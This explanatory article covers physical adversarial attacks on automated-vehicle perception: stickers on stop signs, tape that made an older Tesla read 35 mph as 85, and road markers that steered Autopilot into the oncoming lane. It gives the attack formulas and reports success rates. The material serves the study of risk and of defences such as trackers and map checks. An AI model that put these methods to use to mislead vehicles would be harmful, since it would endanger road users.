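# Physical adversarial attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, and what they show about crash risk

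## How an automated vehicle sees the road and how it can be misled

An automated vehicle does some or all of its own steering, accelerating and braking. To do this, it must keep track of the signs that apply, the lanes, other road users and any obstacles. Perception is the part of the driving system that extracts this information from camera images and other sensor data. Most of it consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise things from large collections of labelled examples.

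A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, a surface or the light in the world that causes a machine to misperceive its surroundings. Stickers on a stop sign are the best-known example. Researchers began studying such attacks on driving systems in 2017. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 53 papers over the first five years, more than 86% of them about perception. Many of these papers report how often a model misread an image, but how often a car would crash also depends on what the car does with the image afterwards.

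### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its forward-facing camera might capture twenty still images, or frames, a second. The sign is tiny at first and grows as the car gets closer. Its width in the image is s = fL/D, where f is the focal length of the lens, L is the sign's real width and D is its distance, so halving the distance doubles the width in the image.

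Each frame passes to an object detector, a neural network that draws a labelled box around every object it recognises. How far away it can recognise an object depends on the network. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by Wang, Luo and colleagues, reports results for an unaltered sign on a real road. An old detector, YOLO v2, found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in about a third of the frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none from farther away. Its successor, YOLO v3, found the sign in every frame at 15 to 20 metres.

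Single frames are unreliable, so a tracker joins the detections over time. It opens a record of an object only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and it deletes the record only after several consecutive misses. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, opens a record after four frames and deletes it after six misses. Autoware.AI, another driving system, uses three and five, and one research design uses four and forty. At 30 mph and twenty frames a second, a car travels 4 metres during six missed frames and about 27 metres during forty.

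The planner works from the tracker's list. A tracked stop sign gives it a line to stop at, and a controller turns the plan into braking. A car braking from speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Wang and colleagues used 6 metres per second squared for the hardest braking and 3.4 for gentler braking, which give stopping distances of 15 and 26 metres from 30 mph. If the tracker has no sign on record when the car gets that close, the car can no longer stop at the line, even if the detector reads the sign correctly a moment later. Misreadings from very far away matter little, because the detector would miss an ordinary sign at that range.

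Some designs replace these stages with a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into driving commands. In a 2022 description that is now dated, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry used end-to-end networks only for demonstrations and otherwise kept almost entirely to separate modules, because engineers can debug them and add fixed safety rules.

### Who is supposed to be watching the road

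Most regulators use SAE International's scale, which sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Both levels are usually called driver assistance, and a human must supervise the whole time. Level 3 drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 vehicle is driverless, so no human is responsible for taking over, but it drives only within set limits, such as part of one city. No vehicle has reached Level 5, which would have no such limits.

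Nearly all the automated cars that people own are driver-assistance cars. Their systems include Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, "Full Self-Driving", as well as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Many more cars have only traffic sign recognition, which reads signs and shows them on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of it at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

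Most driverless vehicles are taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running them in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Tesla now has vehicles in both classes. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the company's taxis in Austin appeared to be operating fully autonomously. By early November, Tesla was offering rides without safety staff on board in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026)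 reported that the company put its Cybercab on sale to the public later that month, with deliveries possible from December. The car has no steering wheel, and *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) noted that its first buyers would not be able to use it.

### Adversarial examples

The weakness that attackers exploit came to light in image recognition, well away from any road. Write x for an image, as a long list of pixel values, and f(x) for the label that a network assigns to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change δ that would give the image a wrong label y′ of their choosing:

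minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y′

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the altered pixels must stay within the normal range of brightness. The researchers found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, a well-known network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

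Whether a change to an image misleads a network depends more on the direction of the change than on its strength. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly legible to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an image can mislead a model. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel with a positive weight is raised by a tiny amount ε and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by ε, all the changes push the score in the same direction, and it rises by εmn. This shift can be large because n can be in the hundreds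 of thousands for a colour photograph. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

Real networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work, and proposed a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures the error that the network is trained to reduce, and ∇ₓJ shows how J changes with each pixel. Their main evidence for the explanation was that such a crude method fooled a wide variety of models. Yan and Yin's *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) reviewed a decade of attacks and defences and still called this weakness a huge risk for automated driving. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the weakness as widespread in the standard type of image network.

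### Why the street is harder than the screen

In these experiments the researcher edits the pixels directly. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car can only change physical objects, which gives them less control over the image the camera records. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed the obstacles to doing this with a road sign. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change as the car moves. Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the lens or the sign. The attacker controls the sign but not the background. A change too faint for the camera to register has no effect, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

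Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much printing and photography alone weaken an attack. They printed altered images, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on under indoor light, and ran the photographs through the network. Printing and photography tended to destroy the finely tuned changes. With the most refined attack, the network labelled 1% of the altered images correctly in digital form and 60% after they were printed and photographed. With the cruder fast gradient method, it labelled 36% correctly both before and after.

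A moving car also sees a sign from changing distances. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported that altered stop signs misled a detector only from a small range of distances. They suggested that adversarial examples might prove to be a curiosity unless someone could make ones that worked under most viewing conditions.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so that same year, for objects if not for traffic. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for one image:

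maximise, over altered versions x′, the average of log P(y′ | t(x′)) for views t drawn from a set T

P is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, and each t stands for one combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. A second term keeps the alteration visually small. The researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern computed this way, and the network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and as a turtle in two. A wider range of views generally required a larger alteration, so an attack that works along a whole approach road is likely to be visible. Attackers have mostly accepted this and used an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers one limited area and is optimised by computer to mislead a vision model.

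Printing remains an obstacle to invisible changes. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), it again removed faint changes computed in the ordinary way, but changes computed to allow for the distortion survived, in many cases cutting the network's accuracy to zero. The test used phone photographs of six flat printouts, which are very different conditions from viewing a sign at 40 metres.

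### Kinds of attack and two ways of counting success

Computing ∇ₓJ requires full knowledge of the model, and an attack that relies on such knowledge is called a white-box attack. Carmakers do not publish their models, but an outsider can compute the attack on another model and then try it on the carmaker's, which is called a black-box transfer attack. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes, though the overlap varies widely. Among the digit-recognition networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, examples made for one network fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Wang and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic threat to commercial cars.

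A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object or sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. An appearing attack needs only three or four consecutive false detections for the tracker to open a record, but a hiding attack has to keep a sign hidden for as long as the sign matters. Some production cars make hiding attacks harder still through spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a single successful detection defeats the attack.

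Component-level success is the share of images or frames that the perception model gets wrong under attack. System-level success is the share of trials in which the whole vehicle behaves wrongly or gives its driver wrong information. The two rates can differ widely. When Wang and colleagues simulated a car with the detection errors caused by published stop-sign attacks, the strongest attack fooled its detector in 71% of cases, but the car never ran the sign. They then designed attacks around the braking distance, and these often made the car run the sign. Their simulation may also have made the tracker look more reliable than it is, because it chose at random which frames the detector missed. Consecutive real frames look alike, so misses probably come in runs.

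A test's results can be trusted only if the car's reactions affect what it sees next, because a car that brakes late gets different images from one that brakes early. Tests that include this feedback are called closed-loop, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for running them on real hardware. Most attackers know little about the later stages of the driving system. In nearly all the attacks that *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers, the attackers had no prior knowledge of the system as a whole.

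### Five links from an altered sign to a crash

For an attack to end in a crash, five things have to be true together.

1. The attack is in place. Someone has made the altered object and put it where cars pass, and nobody has removed it.
2. The model errs, at the distances that matter and for enough frames.
3. The vehicle acts on the error. A tracker may smooth it away, and a car that only displays signs will misinform its driver but will not brake or speed up.
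4. Nobody and nothing corrects it.
5. Another road user or an obstacle is in the way. A car that runs a hidden stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law and drives on.

The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities of five links, each conditional on the earlier links having held. A crash can therefore be very unlikely even when the second link has a high probability. Experiments also fix some of the other links by design. The researcher puts up the sign, which makes the first link certain, and keeps people away, which removes the fifth. Wang and colleagues, for example, drove their test cars at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park.

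Driver assistance and driverless vehicles differ most at the fourth link. A stop sign with a patch on it still looks like a stop sign to a person, so an attentive driver can brake, and the danger is that the driver has stopped paying attention. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so any correction has to come from the machine, through a stored map, a second kind of sensor such as radar or lidar, or a planner that slows down at junctions anyway. If those fail for one car, they may well fail for every car in the fleet with the same software.

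## Stickers and tape on road signs

The best-known altered stop sign comes from Eykholt and colleagues, whose 2017 paper also listed the obstacles to misleading a moving camera. To overcome them, they devised Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method that computes either a full-size poster to lay over the sign or a few black and white stickers. Either is meant to make the network misread the stop sign specifically as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The researchers made some of the stickers look like graffiti, because people are used to vandalised signs and pay them little attention.

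### How RP2 computes an alteration

Like expectation over transformation, RP2 optimises an average over many views. It searches for the pattern δ that gives the lowest value of this sum:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y′)

The last term favors patterns that make the network misread the sign. Each xᵢ is an image of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in image i. J measures how far the network's answer is from the wrong label y′, so J is small when the network answers "Speed Limit 45". The earlier work on the 3D-printed turtle used only computer-simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues expected simulation to miss some physical effects, so they also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They then added simulated changes in brightness and position.

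M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, the researchers first let the pattern spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the network was easiest to mislead. The researchers then put the stickers there and recomputed the pattern.

The first term, ‖M·δ‖, is the size of the change, and λ sets its weight, so a higher λ gives a fainter pattern. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A printable colour is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero.

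RP2 is a white-box attack. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could get a close copy of a car's network by reverse engineering its software, but they left testing the attack on unknown models for future work.

### What the RP2 tests measured

The researchers trained two networks as targets for their attacks. One recognised 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of its test images. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was right on 95.7%. For the stationary tests, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, some at steep angles. They then mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They tested every tenth frame.

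| Alteration to the stop sign | Network | Positions that gave the intended wrong label | Drive-by frames that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American signs | 10 of 15 | no test |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The intended label was a 45 mph limit for the American network and a limit of 80 for the German one. The graffiti-style stickers failed five times, four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet. A car that close to a stop sign has either begun to brake or can no longer stop in time, so these failures would do little to protect it. But some of the successes were narrow. From one position, the American network gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being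 a stop sign.

In all these tests, the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so the network did not have to find it. The network was a classifier, meaning that it only chose a label for the cropped image. The car in the drive-by tests carried the phone and did not react to the network's output. When the researchers made the cropping partly random, but kept at least most of the sign in each crop, the rate of intended errors fell to 70% on the American network and 60% on the German one. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%.

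### The dispute over detectors

An automated vehicle has to detect a sign before it can classify it. A group at the University of Illinois doubted that altered signs could mislead an object detector.

In a July 2017 study, Lu and colleagues fixed prints of altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln with a webcam on the windscreen, running the detector YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely made a mistake. On one drive, it took the sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others, so a majority vote over the frames would have given the right answer. In a test with smaller prints, YOLO detected signs with one kind of alteration 45% as often as ordinary signs from half a metre away and 96% as often from a metre and a half. However, these alterations came from older methods that made no allowance for distance, so the study did not test RP2.

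In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's published pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Cropping every picture to the edge of the sign and resizing it makes the sign always fill the image, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around the sign, but never exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. The detector also processes the surroundings and more of the sign's detail. The RP2 classifiers used 32-by-32-pixel images, while each of YOLO's predictions drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels.

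This was a strong objection to treating the RP2 results as a threat to cars, and Eykholt and colleagues accepted the distinction, stating in the final version of their paper that attacks on detectors are outside its scope. But the October test could not show that detectors were safe. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for two small classifiers, so trying them on YOLO was a black-box transfer attack. Its failure is little evidence about how stickers computed for YOLO itself would perform. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector.

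*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) described printed objects that misled two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though only with large changes to the image. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported that YOLO v2 missed a stop sign with new stickers on it until the camera was close.

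The RP2 team gave its full reply the following year. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes, and a single confident one is enough to reveal the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore replaced J with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

J = max over all boxes of P(stop sign)

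The early patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random while computing the new ones. They also made the patterns smoother, because speckled ones lost their effect with distance. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The researchers computed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

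| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures show that a printed sign can fool a detector. They do much less to answer the doubt Lu and colleagues had raised in July about whether a sign could stay hidden for most of a car's approach. Filming began about 9 metres (30 feet) from the sign. At the hardest braking that Wang and colleagues assumed, a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at less than about 23 mph. A faster car would have to decide to brake before it reached the point where filming began.

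The averages also don't show the order of the frames. Outdoors, YOLO v2 still detected the stickered sign in 84 of 230 frames. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that a real car would rely on the majority of frames, but Apollo's tracker opens a record after four detections in a row. The overall rate therefore matters less than whether four of the 84 detections came in a row, and how far the car was from the sign when they did. Eykholt and colleagues described their target as one component in isolation and left the effect on a complete vehicle as an open question.

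The same paper includes an early example of an "appearing" attack. With several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and the camera within 10 feet, YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### Longer range and newer detectors

Researchers refer to the two best-known successors of RP2 as SIB and FTE, after the first words of their papers' titles. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) describes SIB, which attacks YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN from up to 25 metres away, roughly the distance a car needs to brake gently from 30 mph.

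A neural network processes an image in layers. RP2 works only on the final answer, while SIB also disturbs the layers in between, so that less of the sign's appearance gets through to the end. Its hiding attack minimises

α·C + β·P + c/D

where C is the network's confidence that a box contains any object, P is the probability that the object is a stop sign, and D is the difference between the network's internal activity for the altered sign and for an ordinary one. The constants α, β and c set the balance. Because D is in the denominator, the sum gets smaller as the difference grows.

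Zhao and colleagues' other improvement was to compute their patterns on realistic street scenes collected online. They did this because detectors learn from pictures of stop signs on poles beside roads and use those surroundings to help recognize the signs. In straight-on views, patterns computed with random backgrounds hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 31% of frames. Realistic backgrounds raised this to 53%, and disturbing the inner layers raised it to 60%.

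The surroundings mattered just as much during testing. YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in every frame when the sign was indoors without a pole, but in only 53% of frames when it was on a pole outdoors, as real stop signs are. Laboratory tests can therefore make a hiding attack look nearly twice as effective as it is on the street.

The hiding attack worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a detector has more detail to use when the sign appears larger. The appearing attack worked better up close, where the detector could see enough detail in the printed poster to recognise it as a sign. To widen the appearing attack's range, the researchers nested one pattern inside another, one for distant views and the other for near ones.

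They also tested both attacks from a car moving at 6 and 30 km/h. The hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%. A passenger filmed the sign with a phone and the researchers ran the detectors on the recording, so this test also did not involve the car's own systems.

How well SIB transferred to other detectors depended on the model used to compute its patterns. Outdoors, hiding patterns computed for Faster R-CNN worked on four other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while those computed for YOLO v3 mostly worked in fewer than 20%. An attacker who cannot examine the target detector cannot know in advance which model's patterns will transfer better.

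In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE), Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked the newer YOLO v5 with an altered 40 km/h speed limit sign. To simulate the faults of a camera in a car, they added blur for vibration and lowered the resolution for distance. YOLO v5 makes 25,200 predictions for each image, most of them about other parts of the scene. FTE keeps only the few that overlap the sign and computes the pattern from those. In 2017, Lu and colleagues had tried to suppress a detector's entire output, and they admitted that much of the effort went to things unrelated to the sign.

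Jia and colleagues tested attacks with four different goals on a drive at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The hiding attack made YOLO v5 miss the altered sign in 96% of frames. The other attacks made it mistake the sign for some other sign in 90% of frames, read it as a 60 km/h limit in 93%, and detect a nonexistent sign in 60%. They also ran more than 1,000 video clips from different positions and in different light, and the results varied widely. On a cloudy day, the hiding attack worked in only half of the frames at 25 to 30 metres when the camera faced the sign. At night, light reflecting off the sign could wash out the pattern. At a distance of 20 to 25 metres, the detector read the sign as a 60 km/h limit 54% of the time when the sign was 1.5 metres high and 96% of the time when it was 5.5 metres high.

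On four other detectors, the hiding attack worked in 71% to 98% of frames. The attack meant to make a detector read 40 as 60 worked in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 46% on another detector, 2% on a third and none on the fourth. Jia and colleagues explained that a hiding attack only has to destroy the features a network uses to recognize a sign, whereas an attack that aims for a specific misreading also has to imitate the features of a different sign. If they are right, making a stop sign read as a speed limit, the most alarming kind of result, is also the least likely to carry over from a researcher's model to an unfamiliar car.

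They then drove a new 2021 car, whose make they did not name, past the signs. The car could read only speed limits, and it displayed each limit after passing the sign. It displayed 40 for the ordinary sign, but not for the sign from the hiding attack or the one designed to look like any other sign. The attacks therefore transferred to a production car, but the paper gives no count of repeated passes, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The display was missing a number, but the driver could still read the sign.

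Researchers have continued to develop sign attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* dates from November 2025, and other groups have used infrared light instead of visible stickers. Retests of RP2, SIB and FTE in simulated driving and on production cars show more clearly how such attacks affect a whole vehicle.

### The tape that turned 35 into 85

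Before Jia and colleagues tested altered signs on a commercial system, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that printed speed limit signs consistently misled a car's sign reader in real driving. The researchers computed the signs without access to the car's software.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the computer-security company McAfee, describes tests in which a car also acted on the error. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. McAfee's researchers first reproduced the academic work on stop signs. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team switched to speed-limit signs, which some cars used to set their cruise control. In the laboratory, the team made stickers that caused their own classifier, connected to a webcam, to classify a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. The stickers also caused errors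 in three widely used image networks.

They then tested signs with stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras to many carmakers. The car read the 35 mph sign as 85 almost at once and repeatedly. The team reduced the number of stickers to find the point at which the error would stop, but the car still displayed 85 when they had gone from four stickers to a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, on the 3.

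These Teslas had a feature called Speed Assist, which determined the speed limit. Drivers could set the cruise control to that limit by tapping its lever twice to switch it on. McAfee found that the cars seemed to accelerate only after this double tap, and only with the first implementation of the feature. Under those conditions, a misread sign led to the wrong speed every time.

According to Stumpf (2020), the car in the demonstration rolled slowly past the sign and displayed 85, then accelerated when the driver switched on the cruise control. The driver began braking at about 50 mph (The Register, 2020), and no car in the test reached 85.

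McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced a plan to fix the older system. The tape did not fool Mobileye's latest camera when the researchers tried it on a 2020 vehicle, though they called this testing "very limited". The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs.

The vulnerable Teslas date from September 2014 to October 2016, so the youngest are now ten years old. Stumpf estimated in 2020 that there were about 50,000 of them. He also calculated from Mobileye's sales figures that up to 5.7 million vehicles of various makes might contain the EyeQ3. Nobody appeared to have tested the other makes. A misread sign would affect their speed only if their cruise control used the sign reading.

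Mobileye rejected the description of the test as an adversarial attack. CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* quotes the company's statement that the alterations "can confuse a human eye". *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that Mobileye also said it had designed the system to assist a human driver, not for autonomous driving.

The company had a point about the tape. RP2, SIB and FTE exploit differences between how networks and people see, whereas a line across a 3 makes it look more like an 8 to people as well. The final version of the attack needed no computation. But the tape was still a deliberate change that made a camera misread a sign, and many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. The car also accepted an 85 mph limit on a road built for 35. Most drivers who misread the digit would doubt that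 limit when they looked at the rest of the street.

McAfee wrote that someone could use such an attack to cause harm but called the work "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to bother until truly autonomous vehicles existed, and he hoped that manufacturers would have dealt with such flaws by then. Driverless taxis have since begun operating in several cities, so the first half of his forecast is no longer very reassuring. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried. She pointed out that an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings, not to its computers.

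### How long a driver would have

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph when its cruise control switches to a limit of 85 mph. We assume it accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is steady but not especially hard. The car has to gain 50 mph, or 22.4 metres per second, which takes 22.4/1.5 ≈ 15 seconds. The last column uses the hard braking of 6 metres per second squared from the stop-sign example and leaves out the driver's reaction time.

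| Time since the car began to accelerate | Speed | Distance travelled | Distance needed to brake to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 35 mph | 0 m | 20 m |
| 3 seconds | 45 mph | 54 m | 34 m |
| 4.5 seconds | 50 mph | 85 m | 42 m |
| 10 seconds | 69 mph | 231 m | 78 m |
| 15 seconds | 85 mph | 400 m | 120 m |

At twice the acceleration, the car would reach 85 mph in about 7.5 seconds and 200 metres.

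The driver would have several chances to notice. The display shows 85 before the driver taps the lever, and someone who has just set the cruise control is likely to be watching what it does. The driver then expects the car to hold its speed but is pushed back into the seat as it accelerates. Within three seconds the car is going 10 mph too fast, and the wind and tyres are louder. Touching the brake stops the acceleration, as it did in the test.

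A driver who looked at a phone for ten seconds would miss most of the acceleration. The car would then be doing 69 mph and would need almost four times as much road to stop as it did at 35. However, Stumpf noted that this kind of cruise control sets its speed mainly by the vehicle ahead, and the speed limit is only one of its other inputs. The car would reach 69 mph only if the lane ahead was clear, so the danger would come from a bend, a junction or a person stepping into the road.

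### Checking a sign against a map

A car can catch an error of this size by comparing the speed limit its camera reads with the one stored in a map for that stretch of road. In 2020, Beene reported that manufacturers were adding maps to their systems for this purpose. Mobileye said at the time that autonomous vehicles would use maps built from data collected by many cars, as well as sensors. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the limit from cameras, map data or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the system gives a warning or gradually slows the car, and the driver can override it.

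It is hard to decide what a car should do when its map and camera give different speed limits. The map may be out of date or lack a temporary limit at roadworks, and a car that always used the map would disregard the roadworks signs. The camera may misread a sign, miss it behind a lorry or pick up one that applies to a side road, and a car that always relied on the camera would have no protection against tape on a sign.

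One compromise is to accept a sign only when its speed limit is plausible for that road. The rule would reject 85 where the mapped limit is 35, but it might well accept 45. An attacker could still cause a smaller error, which the driver would have more time to correct. The rule could also treat readings below the mapped limit differently from those above it, since slowing down for a false sign is usually less dangerous than speeding up for one.

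Some cars only display the misread limit, while in others the cruise control can adopt it, with or without the driver's confirmation. A confirmation step gives the driver a chance to catch the error, as in the 2016 Teslas, which displayed 85 before the double tap. A driverless vehicle has to rely more on the comparison with the map, which cannot help when an attack hides a temporary sign that the map does not contain.

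## Marks on the road that steer lane-keeping systems

Misread lane lines affect a car's controls more directly than misread speed limits do. A lane-keeping system uses the lines to adjust the steering many times a second, without the driver's confirmation.

### From lane lines to a steering angle

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how a typical system works. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve to each set of points and plans a path halfway between the two curves:

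ρ(d) = ½ [l(d) + r(d)]

Here l(d) and r(d) are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at a distance d ahead of the car. If a false mark shifts the detected left line by a metre, the planned path shifts by half a metre. A controller calculates the steering angle that will keep the car on this path, and a motor turns the steering towards that angle.

Most of the research uses OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company Comma.ai that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Its code is public, so researchers can examine every step. OpenPilot looks for lane lines in 20 images a second. On the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, it can turn the steering wheel by at most 1.25 degrees between one image and the next. At 45 mph, misreading a single image therefore moves the car sideways by at most about 0.3 millimetres.

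The drift grows quickly if the error persists. Suppose the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate. The sideways distance is then roughly

y ≈ v²ωt³/6L

where v is the car's speed, ω is the rate at which the front wheels turn, t is the time and L is the distance between the axles. Because y depends on the cube of t, doubling the time multiplies the drift by eight. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, whose front wheels turn one-fifteenth as far as the steering wheel, the drift at 45 mph is about 9 centimetres after half a second and 73 centimetres after a full second.

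An attack on lane-keeping therefore has to work on many images in a row, and the car's movement changes those images. Once the first error has turned the car slightly to the left, the camera records the road from a new position and angle, and a pattern computed for a car in the middle of the lane may stop working. OpenPilot's network also carries some information over from each image to the next, because lane lines rarely change suddenly.

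### Stickers at an intersection

The best-known test on a factory-fitted system is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. The researchers gained full control of the computer that runs Autopilot in a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. They then steered the car with a gamepad, but they did this through an ordinary computer break-in that did not involve the car's perception.

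In the lane tests, the break-in let the researchers feed altered images to the neural network and see which lines it detected. An attacker who already knew which stickers to use would not need access to the victim's car. Tesla fixed the vulnerability in a later software release.

The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from the system. Heavy digital noise around the line removed it from the network's output, but fainter noise made almost no difference. They then put patches around a line on a real road, and the line disappeared from the car's display. They thought even the smallest change they made was conspicuous enough to alert the driver. They concluded that it was hard to hide a line from Tesla's lane detection discreetly, and suspected that the company had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

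Because the network could find a lane line from a few fragments, the researchers thought it might also find one where there was none. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image was enough to make it detect a line with high confidence. The researchers then stuck a few small markers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. With Autosteer on, the car followed the markers to the left as it crossed. It then treated a line that should have been on its left as the right-hand edge of its lane, and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers did not report the car's speed or the number of attempts.

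Tesla replied that the scenario was unrealistic and that a driver could take over at any time, but it did not dispute that the car had misread the road. The company was relying on the driver to correct the error, and an attentive driver would have a good chance of noticing that the car was heading for the wrong side of the road.

### Why the network accepts faint lines

In 2021, members of the same lab and university researchers published a peer-reviewed follow-up on the same model of car with the same software version. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, set out to find the least visible mark that would produce the clearest false lane line. They gave each candidate mark x a score:

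S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_mark(x)

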